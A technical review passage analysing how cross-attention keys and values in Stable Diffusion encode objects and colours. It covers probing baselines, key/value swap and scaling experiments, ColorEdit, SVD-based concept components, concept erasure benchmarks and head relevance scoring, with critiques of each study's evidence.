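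Not everyone agrees that probes should be simple. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue for the most accurate probe available, since it gives the best estimate of how much information the vectors contain. For keys and values, there is a good reason to use a linear probe. A head uses a key only through its dot product with a query, and it multiplies a value by a fixed output matrix, so a linear probe tests for distinctions in the form the head uses.

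### A head cannot create a linear distinction

The keys' own linearity puts a limit on what any of these methods can find. Suppose a probe with weights w reads the colour from a head's keys. Each key is k = cW_K, where c is the text embedding, so

k·w + b = (cW_K)w + b = c(W_K w) + b

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the text embedding, with weights W_K w, that gives exactly the same scores. Any linear distinction in the keys therefore already exists in the embeddings, and the same is true of values. Non-linear probes can't find information in the keys or values that the embeddings lack either. Pimentel and colleagues use the data-processing inequality, which states that no function of a vector can contain more information about a label than the vector itself.

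A head can change the size of a distinction between embeddings. If two embeddings differ by Δ, their keys differ by ΔW_K, which may be long, short or zero. Suppose object differences are ten times as large as colour differences in the embeddings, and the head discards the object differences and keeps the rest. Its keys will form perfect colour clusters that are invisible in a plot of the embeddings, even though the head has added no information.

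Every plot or score therefore needs two baselines. One is the same analysis on the raw text embeddings, with the same prompts, token and labels. The other is a random projection, which replaces W_K with a matrix of the same size whose entries are drawn from a normal distribution. Apart from an overall scale, this preserves squared distances on average, with a typical error of √(2/d) for a head of width d, or 22% at width 40, 16% at 80 and 11% at 160. If the embeddings have clear colour clusters, a random matrix will usually preserve them, so similar clusters in a head's keys would not show that the head has learned anything about colour.

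Repeating the random projection 200 times gives a range to compare the head with. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Colour's share in the keys | In the raw embeddings | In random projections | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 7–14% | The head amplifies colour differences |
| 11% | 10% | 7–14% | The head treats colour much as a random matrix would |
| 1% | 10% | 7–14% | The head discards most colour differences |

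A trained W_K stretches some directions much more than others, but a plain random matrix does not. A stricter baseline randomises only the head's main directions and keeps its singular values, which are the amounts by which it stretches those directions.

Accuracy on new objects can still be higher for keys than for embeddings, because 40 weights per colour are easier to estimate from 80 training examples than 768. The extra accuracy means the colour is easier to learn from a small sample, not that the keys contain more information about it. The random projection has the same small width, so comparing it with the keys helps separate this effect from the effect of the head's training.

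In *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025) show how much the raw-embedding baseline can matter. They used 1,000 single-noun prompts, such as "bear", and human ratings of each noun on 229 attributes, such as whether it is dangerous or red. They used a version of Stable Diffusion with the CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder and reduced the vectors with PCA, keeping about 120 components for CLIP. They then trained linear probes on 800 nouns at a time and tested them on the other 200.

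Nearly all the attributes were readable from the U-Net. For the final latent image, 99.74% of the probes beat shuffled ratings. But the average error was lowest at the output of CLIP, before the U-Net had done anything, and Braunstein and colleagues conclude that the U-Net mainly acts as a visual decoder. They probed image features rather than keys or values, and the properties that people associate with a noun are not the same as a colour named in the prompt. Still, anyone who reads "red" from a head without checking the embeddings risks crediting the head with information that was already in them.

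### Too few words, one large dimension, too many heads

A linear probe can fit any labels perfectly when there are fewer words than dimensions, as long as no word's key is an exact linear combination of the others. In a head of width 160, for example, it can split 100 keys into any two groups. At width 80 it can still fit practically every random division of those keys into two groups, but at width 40 it can fit only about 4% of them. Training accuracy will therefore look best in the widest heads of Stable Diffusion 1.x, whatever they encode, so only accuracy on new words is worth reporting.

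Having too few prompts also makes PCA less reliable. The centred keys of 100 prompts span at most 99 dimensions, so in a head of width 160 at least 61 components have zero variance, and many of the others may reflect the choice of words. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, had a similar problem when they removed concepts such as Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used a small set of concepts that they wanted to preserve to estimate how values vary, but the set had far fewer concepts than the values have dimensions. To make the resulting matrix invertible, they added a constant to its diagonal, a technique known as shrinkage. This works for their purpose but does not improve a PCA plot, because it raises every λ by the same amount and leaves the components unchanged. Adding words does help, as does repeating the PCA without some of the objects to see whether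 the top components stay the same.

A single coordinate with a very large spread can also dominate the plot. Suppose the four example prompts appear in two templates, and a third coordinate is 10 in one template and −10 in the other. Its variance is 100, so the template accounts for 91% of the total, colour for 8% and object for 1%. The top component then reflects only the template. A large coordinate that is the same for every prompt has no effect, since centring removes it.

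The component's weights show whether one coordinate dominates, and plotting the second and third components may bring the colours back. Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation is a common remedy, but in the original four-point example it would give colour and object 50% each and erase the difference that PCA had found. It is safer to show the results with and without this step.

Choosing the best plot out of 128 is perhaps the easiest way to fool oneself. If each head had a 5% chance of showing a convincing colour pattern by luck, about six heads would show one. The chance of finding at least one would be 99.9% if the heads were independent. The heads are not independent, because they all receive the same embeddings, so an accident in the choice of words can appear in many of them at once.

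One solution is to choose the head using half of the objects and report its score on the other half. Another is to shuffle the colour labels in the same way for every head, record the highest score among all 128, and repeat this many times. The highest score with the real labels should exceed nearly all of the highest scores from the shuffles. Testing each head separately takes many shuffles, because the usual threshold of 0.05 divided by 128 heads is 0.00039, and the smallest p-value that N shuffles can produce is 1/(N + 1). The 2,500 shuffles that Braunstein and colleagues used for each probe could reach only 0.00040, slightly above that threshold. A grid with the scores of all 128 heads also lets readers see whether the chosen one is typical.

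### How many such plots exist

There appear to be no published PCA, t-SNE or UMAP plots of the keys or values of prompt words, head by head, in a text-to-image model. Park and colleagues computed the keys of concept words in each of the 128 heads of Stable Diffusion 1.x, but used them to score the heads. Existing plots show other parts of the model.

The closest examples come from *Be Yourself* (Dahary, Patashnik and colleagues, 2024), which studied why two similar animals in one picture often take on each other's features. Dahary and colleagues applied PCA to cross-attention queries, which come from image positions rather than words, and coloured each point by the subject at that position. The queries for a kitten and a puppy were mixed in Stable Diffusion's layers at all three grid sizes they plotted, while those for a lizard and a fruit overlapped only on the finest grid. Dahary and colleagues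 attribute this second overlap to similar textures. The plots cover only a few examples, and they show only two components, so queries that look mixed may still be separate in the other dimensions.

Wang and colleagues plotted T5 encoder embeddings with all three methods and found clear groups for spatial relations such as "above", but these embeddings had not yet been turned into keys by any head. *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models* (2025) applied PCA to the autoencoder's compressed versions of 300 plain coloured images and found that brightness and hue lie along separate directions. This result concerns the autoencoder, not the prompt. Other work has applied PCA to the U-Net's image features, but Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram point out in *Revelio* that one well-known analysis used only 20 pictures of human-like figures. So it is still an open question, even for Stable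 Diffusion 1.4, whether a typical head's keys or values group coloured objects by colour, by object or by neither.

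## What keys and values each contribute to objects and colours

A plot or probe can show that a head's values differ between "red" and "blue", but not whether the difference affects the picture. To find that out, an investigator has to change the keys or the values and generate an image. Changing a word in the prompt isn't enough, because it changes both at once. But a head can also combine the keys of one prompt with the values of another:

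softmax(QK₁ᵀ / √d) V₂

To test colour, one could take the keys from "a blue car" and the values from "a red car", which have the same number of tokens. If the car turns red and stays in the same place, the values supplied the colour.

Patashnik, Garibi and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, ran this kind of swap with objects. They started each image with one prompt, such as "Two puppies on grass", and introduced a second, such as "Two flowers on grass", after about six of 50 denoising steps. When only the values came from the second prompt, the model generated flowers arranged like the puppies, with a black flower in place of a black puppy. When only the keys came from the second prompt, the model still generated puppies. When both came from the second prompt, the model generated flowers, but the image followed the puppies'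 arrangement less closely.

Patashnik and colleagues conclude that values control an object's shape and appearance, and that keys hardly affect either. But they show only three pairs of prompts, and they started the swap after the layout had begun to form, so the test may understate what keys do.

When Yi and colleagues swapped end tokens in Stable Diffusion 1.5, most of the effect likewise came from the values. Swapping the keys barely changed the attention weights, but these were the keys of the end marker and padding, so the result is weak evidence about the keys of words such as "red" and "car".

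Fixing the keys does not completely fix where each word acts in the image, because new values affect the queries in later layers and steps. A stricter test reuses the attention maps recorded from the first image. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022) introduced this technique to edit a picture while preserving its layout.

### Scaling a key or a value

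Another way to separate the two roles is to amplify one of them. Suppose token j has the logit ℓ_ij at image position i, and an investigator multiplies its key by s. The logit is a dot product, so it becomes sℓ_ij, while the logits of the other tokens stay the same. The ratio of the token's weight to the combined weight of all the others becomes

A′_ij / (1 − A′_ij) = e^((s−1)ℓ_ij) · A_ij / (1 − A_ij)

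When s is above 1, the token gains attention where its logit is positive and loses it where the logit is negative. In the earlier example, "a red car", "red" had a logit of 1 and a weight of 8% at a position on the car's body. Doubling its key raises the weight to 20% and lowers that of "car" from 62% to 54%. Tripling the key gives the two words 41% each. The picture may therefore lose some of the car's shape as it becomes redder.

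Multiplying the value v_j instead changes the head's output at position i by

(s − 1) A_ij v_j W_O

Doubling the value for "red" in one layer leaves that layer's attention map unchanged, and "car" contributes as much as before. But "red" has twice the effect everywhere it acts, including any places where it shouldn't, so a larger value can't correct a colour that has leaked into the background.

Scaling up a token's key increases its attention where its logit is positive and reduces it where the logit is negative. But the sign is partly arbitrary, because adding the same vector to every key shifts all the logits at a position equally, which doesn't change the softmax output. Adding log s directly to the token's logits avoids this problem because it multiplies the ratio above by s at every position.

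Multiplying the value of "red" causes a similar problem, because each token's value is the average of all the tokens' values plus a difference from that average, and multiplying it amplifies both parts. Scaling only the difference amplifies only what distinguishes "red" from the other tokens.

### Colour editing through values

*ColorEdit* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of scaling in Stable Diffusion 1.4 by using Prompt-to-Prompt to turn a phone red and amplifying either the key or the value of "red". Amplifying the key altered the phone's structure, while amplifying the value changed the colour more stably but still altered the structure somewhat. The result comes from a single phone, but it fits the derivation. The value can also change structure because its effect on the image features carries over to later queries.

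Scaling did not fix every failure. When Yin and colleagues tried to turn a phone white or black, the colour word's attention covered the phone well, but the colour hardly changed. They attribute this to a conflict with colour information already attached to the object.

Their own method therefore leaves the colour word out and adjusts all the values to match those recorded from a reference image of the desired colour. For each coordinate, it computes

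V* = σ_C (V_T − μ_T) / σ_T + μ_C

where μ_T and σ_T are the mean and standard deviation of the target's values over the tokens, and μ_C and σ_C are those of the reference. If three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3 in some coordinate, and the reference has a mean of 10 and twice the spread, the new values are 8, 10 and 12.

The formula has a consequence that Yin and colleagues do not discuss. Attention weights sum to one at every position, so if o_i is the weighted average of the old values there, the average of the new ones is

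o_i* = σ_C (o_i − μ_T) / σ_T + μ_C

Within a layer, every image position thus undergoes the same rescaling and shift, whether it belongs to the object or the background, so the matching itself can't direct the colour to the object. *ColorEdit* directs the colour with a mask of the object. It mixes 10% of the reference's starting latent into the masked area and restores the original background in the last five steps. To preserve the object's shape, it also keeps the source image's self-attention maps, which determine how image positions exchange information.

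Yin and colleagues tested *ColorEdit* on 1,120 generated images of 160 subjects, each recoloured in seven colours. Its error against the target colour, measured in hue, saturation and brightness (HSV), was 56.7, compared with 58.2 to 60.6 for six other editing methods. InstructPix2Pix, a model trained to follow editing instructions, had a lower error on hue alone, at 48.3 compared with 50.8 for *ColorEdit*.

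Human raters saw a much larger difference. Ten people scored 100 edits from 0 to 5, and *ColorEdit* averaged 4.64 for colour, compared with 3.47 for InstructPix2Pix and 1.52 for Prompt-to-Prompt. Yin and colleagues also built ColorBench, a set of 406 photographs that they prepared by hand and paired with recoloured versions. On this set, *ColorEdit* preserved the background best but changed the object's colour less accurately than InstructPix2Pix.

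The versions with parts removed are more useful for understanding values. In the table, lower errors are better, and a structure score of 1 means the edited image has the same structure as the original.

| Version of *ColorEdit* | HSV error | Hue error | Structure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value matching in the first 20% of steps (standard) | 56.7 | 50.8 | 0.83 |
| No value matching | 59.5 | 52.7 | 0.88 |
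| Value matching in the first 50% of steps | 55.9 | 50.9 | 0.72 |
| Value matching in all steps | 56.0 | 52.1 | 0.62 |
| No blending of starting latents | 57.4 | 50.8 | 0.78 |

Without value matching, the object mostly became lighter or darker rather than changing colour. But matching the values for longer badly damaged the structure and barely improved the colour. The values in these layers evidently affect both structure and colour, and stopping the matching early limits the damage to structure.

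### How a reference image could enter the values

*ColorEdit* records values "from the reference image", which is puzzling because the cross-attention values in Stable Diffusion 1.4 depend only on the text, and Yin and colleagues' own equation computes them from the prompt. If they had reconstructed a red image and a blue image with the same prompt, the values would have been identical.

One possible explanation is that the prompt for the reference image named its colour, but Yin and colleagues do not report which prompt they used. Another is that they reconstructed the image with null-text inversion, which adjusts the embedding of the empty prompt at each step until the model reproduces the image. Information from the image can then enter that embedding and the values computed from it. Yin and colleagues also show that reference images in different shades of one hue produced different shades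 in the result. If those images shared a prompt, the values computed from that prompt can't explain the difference.

Colour may also have come from the reference's starting latent. *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models* found that two of the latent's four channels hold most of the information about hue. However, the blended latent is the noisy starting point, not the finished image, and blending without value matching mostly changed the object's brightness. The table therefore supports the view that values transmit colour, but it doesn't show whether that colour came from a word or from the reference image. Repeating the edit without a reference image, using values computed from a plain prompt such as "a red object", would show whether words are enough.

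The puzzle doesn't arise in diffusion transformers, where image tokens have keys and values of their own. *Training-Free Text-Guided Color Editing with Multi-Modal Diffusion Transformer* (2025) applies an approach like *ColorEdit*'s to two such models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev, separating colour from structure by manipulating both attention maps and values. *Dual-Channel Attention Guidance for Training-Free Image Editing Control in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) also treats values as a second means of control alongside the attention weights.

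### Extra values and extra keys

*Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2022) changed keys and values to stop Stable Diffusion 1.4 from giving objects each other's colours. In one prompt, yellow from "a long narrow yellow kitchen" leaked into the "black and white floor tiles". CLIP's left-to-right mixing may explain this, since the embedding of "tiles" can contain information from the earlier word "yellow".

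They encoded each noun phrase separately, so that "tiles" never came after "yellow", and put the resulting embeddings back in their places in the full prompt. This produced three versions of the values, one from the original prompt and one for each of the two replaced phrases. They multiplied all three by the attention map of the original prompt and averaged the results. Because the map is the same each time, this is equivalent to averaging the values first. One third of the new value of "tiles" therefore comes from the separately encoded phrase and two thirds from the original prompt.

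Even this partial change removed the visible yellow from the tiles, although the attention maps stayed similar and the one for "yellow" still covered part of the floor. Feng and colleagues therefore argue that inaccurate attention contributed little to the leak. That is reasonable for this image, but inaccurate attention can matter in others. They also show a bear with a beak-like mouth, which they trace to the word "bird" attending to the bear's face.

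To address missing objects, Feng and colleagues added keys as well as values, so that each phrase produced its own attention map. In a prompt that mentioned a sheep, this gave "sheep" a sheep-shaped map and repaired the layout. Extra values alone cannot do this directly, because they only change what a token contributes to image regions that already attend to it.

The overall gains were modest. Feng and colleagues had human judges compare the method with ordinary Stable Diffusion on captions containing at least two colour words, leaving out the 20% of image pairs that were most similar. The judges said the new method matched the text better in 42% of comparisons and Stable Diffusion did in 36%. Better colours were the reason for only 14% of the new method's wins, or about 6% of all comparisons.

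On simpler prompts, such as "a red apple and a yellow banana", the share of images with both objects in the correct colours rose from 19.2% to 22.7%. The share with both objects in any colour also rose, from 34.5% to 38.0%. Among images that had both objects, the colours were correct 60% of the time, up from 56%. Feng and colleagues do not score extra values and extra keys separately, so the evidence that the two have different effects is a handful of pictures.

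### Colour in the keys

In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) found a case where colour also affects placement. This complicates the idea, which these experiments might suggest, that keys handle objects and values handle colours. A diffusion classifier adds noise to an existing image and chooses the prompt that best helps the model predict that noise. Fathi and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2 as a diffusion classifier on pictures of two objects, such as an orange carrot beside a purple eggplant.

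With the prompt "an orange carrot and another object", the attention map for "carrot" covered the carrot. Changing "orange" to "purple" moved the map to the eggplant. Attention followed colour similarly in a second set of pictures, where the objects had unnatural colours.

The classifier's decisions depended on whether the colours were natural. With natural colours, it chose the object's correct colour 21% of the time and the other object's colour 64% of the time. With unnatural colours, the figures were 62% and 34%. Fathi and colleagues conclude that familiar pairings of colours and objects cause the classifier's errors, while the attention shift comes from how cross-attention works.

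The keys are a likely cause of the shift, since the embedding of "carrot" can contain "purple" and the key is computed from that embedding. The queries could also contribute, because once the first cross-attention layer has added "purple" to the image features, later layers compute different queries from those features. Fathi and colleagues added up the maps from all layers, so their maps could include this effect.

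In the first cross-attention layer, the queries for two prompts are identical if the image, noise and step are the same, because the text has not yet affected the image features. Any difference between the attention maps there must come from the keys. In later layers, an investigator could isolate the effect of the keys by feeding in the same queries for both prompts.

### Splitting a head's output into components

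Swaps and scaling treat a key or value as a whole. Bae and colleagues looked for the parts of each head's OV circuit that carry a particular concept. They used singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple components:

W_OV = σ₁r₁w₁ᵀ + σ₂r₂w₂ᵀ + …

Each component measures how far a text embedding extends along the direction r, multiplies the result by the strength σ, and writes that amount along the direction w in the image features. The r directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the w directions. The 195 cross-attention heads in Stable Diffusion 2.1 have 64 components each, for a total of 12,480.

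To find those for Van Gogh's style, Bae and colleagues compared prompts such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style":

1. Average the token embeddings of each prompt and subtract one average from the other. Call the difference Δc.
2. For every component, calculate its response, σ(Δc·r).
3. Square the responses within a head, add them up and take the square root. The result is the head's concept score, ρ.
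4. Rank the components of all heads together by the absolute size of their responses, and select the top 10% or 20%.
5. Multiply the selected components by a factor α while generating an image. Setting α to 0 removes them, and values above 1 amplify them.

Because the w directions are perpendicular and have length one, ρ is the length of Δc W_OV, the change in what the head would write. SVD is needed only to select components, not to calculate ρ.

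A weaker component can have a larger response than a stronger one. Suppose a head has two components with strengths 3 and 1, and Δc extends 0.1 along the first r direction and 0.4 along the second. The responses are 0.3 and 0.4, and ρ is 0.5. Bae and colleagues found that strong responses to Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso were spread across components of different strengths. They ranked components across all heads because a head with a low ρ may still contain one component that responds strongly.

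### What averaging over tokens does to ρ

The score ρ depends heavily on the averaging in the first step. For a short prompt, the end marker and padding dominate the average, so a head could respond strongly to the redness of "car" and still score low.

Averaging can also cancel real differences. If a head's output shifts in opposite directions for the object word and a padding token, the shifts cancel, even though the head may use them at different places in the image. An unweighted average would match the head's output only if all tokens received equal attention, but in version 1.5 the start marker receives most of it.

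The emphasis on padding is easier to defend for Stable Diffusion 1.4 than for 2.1, the version in which Bae and colleagues analysed the components. Given what *Padding Tone* found about Stable Diffusion 2, ρ in version 2.1 may mostly reflect tokens that contribute little to the picture.

Prompt length also affects the average, so adding "in Van Gogh style" would change it even if the phrase had nothing to do with art. Adding a neutral phrase of the same length instead would show how much of ρ comes from length. Calculating ρ separately for each token would avoid the averaging. *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (2024), which removes concepts from values rather than scoring heads, works on individual tokens and leaves the start marker unchanged because it is the same for every prompt. Even with these changes, ρ would still be higher for heads with large OV matrices.

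### Do the components carry the concept?

Bae and colleagues generated images with only the selected components active. The components for artistic styles produced patterns without the original scene, and those for neon light produced glowing outlines. The components for nudity produced whole human figures, so they carried much more than a single attribute. Removing the top 15% to 20% of components eliminated the concept from their example images, but removing more than 30% could degrade overall image quality.

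Bae and colleagues also used t-SNE to plot head outputs for prompts with and without a concept. The two groups were separate before the top 10% of components were removed and overlapped afterwards. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had selected the components that differed most between the two kinds of prompt, so removing them was bound to bring the groups closer. A better test would select components using some prompts, plot head outputs for others, and compare the result with removing the same number of random components.

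Jaccard similarity measures how much the sets of components selected for two concepts overlap. It is the number of components in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two random selections of 10% would score about 0.05, and two that shared half their components would score 0.33. Most pairs of concepts had low similarity, but Van Gogh and Monet overlapped more.

Such overlap makes it hard to remove a concept without side effects. Upman and colleagues point out that an unwanted concept's value can include structure it shares with other concepts, such as a cartoon look, an artistic texture or the general form of a face. Subtracting everything along that value's direction would weaken the shared structure too.

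Bae and colleagues also checked which words the components match. In the two heads with the highest ρ for nudity, they kept only the part of Δc that lay along the selected r directions and compared it with all 49,408 token embeddings in CLIP's vocabulary. The closest matches included "nude", "naked" and "topless". However, Δc came from prompts about nudity, so the full Δc might have matched the same words. Ranking the words for the full Δc too would show whether selecting the components changes the matches.

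### Removing the components

The strongest evidence comes from removing the top 20% of nudity components in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Bae and colleagues generated images from prompts designed to elicit nudity, then ran a nudity detector on them. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the detector found nudity. For Ring-A-Bell, it shows the first of three prompt sets. UCE and RECE edit the model's weights with a direct formula, and SLD-Strong steers the image away from unwanted content during generation.

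| Method | Ring-A-Bell | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 97.89 | 25.03 | 68.10 | 69.76 | 50.70 |
| Bae and colleagues | 41.05 | 4.24 | 17.60 | 18.54 | 8.45 |
| UCE | 22.11 | 8.06 | 41.00 | 38.05 | 21.13 |
| RECE | 10.53 | 4.24 | 25.00 | 21.46 | 9.15 |
| SLD-Strong | 18.95 | 2.33 | 7.70 | 11.71 | 7.04 |

Removing the components reduced detections on every benchmark, so they contribute to nudity in the images. On Ring-A-Bell, though, detections fell only to 41.05%, and all three other methods did better. SLD-Strong did better than component removal on every benchmark. RECE tied with component removal on I2P but did slightly worse on the last three benchmarks.

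It is less certain whether the selected components are specific to nudity. In version 1.4, 20% is about 2,500 components. Bae and colleagues measured how well images still matched 1,000 ordinary captions and judged their method competitive in balancing removal against quality. General damage to the model is therefore unlikely to explain the whole reduction, but they did not remove 2,500 random components for comparison.

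They mainly studied artistic styles, lighting and nudity. They did not test basic colours, so it isn't known whether "red" depends on a small set of components or whether the same ones are involved for a car and a cup. The crossed prompts could answer this. An investigator could use eight of the ten objects to select components that distinguish "red" from "blue", then remove those components and generate the other two objects. If the components carry colour specifically, the red and blue versions should become closer in colour but keep their shapes, and removing the same number of random components should have much less effect.

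## Scoring heads by concept and testing the scores

Bae and colleagues rank heads by how much a phrase changes what the heads would output. Park and colleagues instead rank heads by comparing their keys with queries from pictures that the model is generating. They give each concept, such as colour or animals, a head relevance vector (HRV), which contains one number for each of the 128 cross-attention heads in Stable Diffusion 1.4. To test the rankings, they weakened the heads in order and recorded when the concept disappeared from the picture.

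### Counting the best match

Park and colleagues started with 34 concepts, ranging from colour and material to weather and brand logos, and used the language model GPT-4o to list ten words for each. The ten colour words are the same as in the crossed prompts above. The researchers also collected 2,100 prompts. Of these, 1,000 have the form "A photo of a {class name}", with class names from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The other 1,100 come from PromptHero, a prompt-sharing website.

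The model generates a picture for each prompt in 50 steps. At every step, the procedure does the following for each head:

1. Pick one word at random for each concept, such as "white" for colour and "dog" for animals.
2. Run the text encoder on each word alone and multiply the embeddings of the word's own tokens by the head's W_K. Leave out the start marker, end marker and padding.
3. Compare these keys with the head's current image queries and apply softmax across the concept words, which gives each word an attention map.
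4. Average each map over all image positions. If a word has several tokens, average over those too.
5. Find the concept with the highest average and add 1 to its count for this head.

The concept words have no effect on the picture, because the model keeps using the keys and values of its own prompt.

Each head has 105,000 counts divided among the 34 concepts, for a total of 13.4 million across all heads. The last step rescales each concept's list so that its 128 numbers add up to 128. An entry of 3 for colour then means that colour came first in that head three times as often as in the average head. Counting first places instead of adding the scores keeps heads with large logits from dominating the result.

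The table shows one update for one head, with invented logits and only three concepts. The picture of a goldfish in water has four positions, two on the fish and two in the water.

| | "white" (colour) | "dog" (animals) | "car" (vehicles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit on the fish | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Weight on the fish | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Logit in the water | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight in the water | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
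| Average over four positions | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.15 |

Animals has the highest average, so its count for this head goes up by 1. Colour's count stays the same, although its average is almost as high. If the fish filled only one of the four positions, the averages would be 0.49 for colour, 0.33 for animals and 0.18 for vehicles, and colour's count would go up instead. The method therefore favours concepts that match large parts of the picture, and a head that responds strongly to small objects may rarely have that response counted.

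Park and colleagues also computed separate vectors for each of the 50 steps. In a t-SNE plot of these 1,700 vectors, the concepts formed separate groups but the steps did not, which suggests that a head matches much the same concepts throughout the generation. As further support, they averaged the vectors over all concepts and found almost no difference between steps. But this average could hardly have varied, because every head adds exactly one count per picture at each step. Before rescaling, its counts for the 34 concepts therefore always add up to 2,100 at each step.

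### Weakening heads in order

If the colour vector is right, weakening the heads with the highest colour scores should remove colour from a picture sooner than weakening those with the lowest. Park and colleagues tested this by multiplying a head's attention maps by −2 for all the words in the prompt, at every denoising step, while leaving the start marker, end marker and padding unchanged. They weakened one more head at a time until they had weakened all 128, once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order. As they went, they measured the CLIP similarity between the pictures and the concept word in the prompt.

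In the earlier example of "a red car", the word "car" had a weight of 0.62 at a position on the car's body. Multiplying this weight by −2 gives −1.24, so the head now subtracts the value of "car" twice as strongly as it had added it. This changes the head's output three times as much as setting the words' weights to zero would.

Multiplying a token's attention map by −2 changes a head's output in the same way as multiplying the token's value by −2. The test therefore changes the heads' outputs, although the scores come from keys. If the concept disappears sooner when the test changes high-scoring heads first, then heads whose keys match a concept also tend to write that concept into their outputs. This finding is useful because the scoring procedure doesn't guarantee it.

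They ran the test on nine concepts. For colour, they combined ten colours with five objects and three random seeds, which gave 150 pictures for each point on the curve. None of the ten colour words, which included coral, teal and khaki, had been used to compute the scores. Four other concepts, including animals and material, also had entirely new test words.

In one example, the look of copper had disappeared after they weakened the 11 heads most relevant to material. When they started with the least relevant heads, it remained visible until they had weakened 71. They summarised each concept in one number, the area between the two similarity curves, which is large when the concept disappears early in one order and late in the other. For comparison, they measured the same area for three random orders, each run forwards and backwards.

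| Concept | HRV order | Random order 1 | Random order 2 | Random order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric patterns | 14.75 | 4.29 | 0.14 | −3.61 |
| Furniture | 14.42 | −5.48 | 8.38 | 2.99 |
| Image style | 9.46 | −1.81 | −1.89 | 2.20 |
| Animals | 8.13 | 3.02 | 0.19 | −2.91 |
| Colour | 7.33 | −1.83 | −3.39 | 5.33 |
| Material | 6.63 | −1.94 | 5.85 | 1.68 |
| Average | 10.12 | −0.63 | 1.55 | 0.95 |

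The area averaged 10.12 for the HRV order and 0.62 for the random orders. The random average is not very informative, because reversing an order swaps the two curves and flips the sign of the area, so the average over enough random orders would be zero. The spread of the random areas around zero is more useful, and the 18 in the table have a root mean square of about 3.8. The HRV areas for geometric patterns and furniture are nearly four times that, but those for colour and material are less than twice that. One random order reached 5.85 for material, close to the HRV order's 6.63, and another reached 5.33 for colour.

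An uninformative ranking would beat three random orders one time in four. If the six tests were independent, it would do so for all six concepts about once in 4,096 tries. The vectors therefore very probably contain real information about heads, but the evidence for colour alone is weak. Testing colour against a hundred random orders would be a better check, but weakening one head at a time in both directions takes about 38,000 pictures per order, at 150 pictures per point. Measuring the similarity only after every tenth head would reduce this to about 4,000 per order.

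CLIP similarity is also an imprecise measure here because it falls both when a bowl is no longer copper and when the whole picture breaks down. For colour, it would be better to isolate the object and measure its colour directly, as Shomer Chai and colleagues did for *Color Bind*, and to check separately that the object is still there.

Park and colleagues repeated the analysis on Stable Diffusion XL, which has 1,300 heads. A sofa disappeared after 211 heads (16%) in the most-relevant-first order and after 711 (55%) in the reverse order. For copper in version 1.4, the shares were 9% and 55%.

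After adding physical and chemical processes to the list of concepts, they also tried a prompt with two concepts in XL, "a plastic car melting". Weakening the heads for processes removed the melting before the car, while weakening the heads for vehicles removed the car first. This is stronger evidence than the copper example, because weakening heads that matter to every picture would have removed both at the same rate. However, weakening the process heads also affected the car's plastic look early on.

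The ranking failed for facial expressions. Stable Diffusion XL drew them correctly, but they didn't disappear any sooner when the heads ranked most relevant were removed first. Park and colleagues suggest that the ten words for this concept, such as "happy" and "crying", may be too broad. They could not test counting or lighting properly because the model often drew the wrong number of objects or the wrong kind of light.

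### Correcting misread words

The vectors can also help when Stable Diffusion misreads a word, for example by drawing lavender flowers for "A vase in lavender color". Park and colleagues multiplied the attention map of "lavender" in each head by

r = 2 × (score for colour) − (score for plants)

A head that scores 3 for colour and 0.5 for plants multiplies the word by r = 5.5. A head with these scores swapped multiplies it by −2, which subtracts the word's value. The average of r over all heads is 1, and a head with r = 1 leaves the word unchanged.

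They tested this on ten prompts that Stable Diffusion 1.4 often misreads, with ten seeds each. According to 36 participants, the share of misread pictures fell from 63.0% to 15.9%. Seven of the ten prompts used the name of a plant or fruit as a colour, such as "mint", "olive" and "plum", so this is fairly direct evidence that the colour scores are useful. But Park and colleagues chose the prompts and concepts by hand. They also did not try the same correction with shuffled scores, so some of the improvement could come from disturbing the usual processing of the word, regardless of which heads are changed. One prompt, "A single rusted nut", was only half corrected. The edible nut disappeared, but no metal nut replaced it.

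The image-editing method adds the scores to Prompt-to-Prompt by multiplying the new word's attention maps by the vector for the attribute being changed. Across five attributes, including colour and material, CLIP similarity between the edited pictures and the new prompt was 2.32% to 11.79% higher than with the best competing methods. In human comparisons for image style and weather, the new method got more than twice as many votes as the runner-up. The scores don't account for all of this improvement, because the method also changes which attention maps are used. When editing "a blue car" into "a red car", it uses the attention map for "red", whereas ordinary Prompt-to-Prompt reuses the map for "blue" in the early steps.

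### Choosing heads for attention maps

In their 2026 follow-up, Park and colleagues used these scores to choose the heads for the animal outlines they compared with DAAM. The table gives the overlap for different numbers of heads at three brightness thresholds.

| Heads used | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 0.7490 | 0.7540 | 0.6261 |
| 20 most relevant | 0.7436 | 0.7001 | 0.5386 |
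| 30 most relevant | 0.7698 | 0.7765 | 0.6785 |
| 40 most relevant | 0.7669 | 0.7412 | 0.6315 |
| 30 least relevant | 0.6654 | 0.6172 | 0.4649 |

The 20 most relevant heads located animals less well than all 128 did at every threshold. A few heads ranked between 21st and 30th may cover parts of the animal that the top 20 miss. If so, a high score is only a rough guide to how useful a head's map is.

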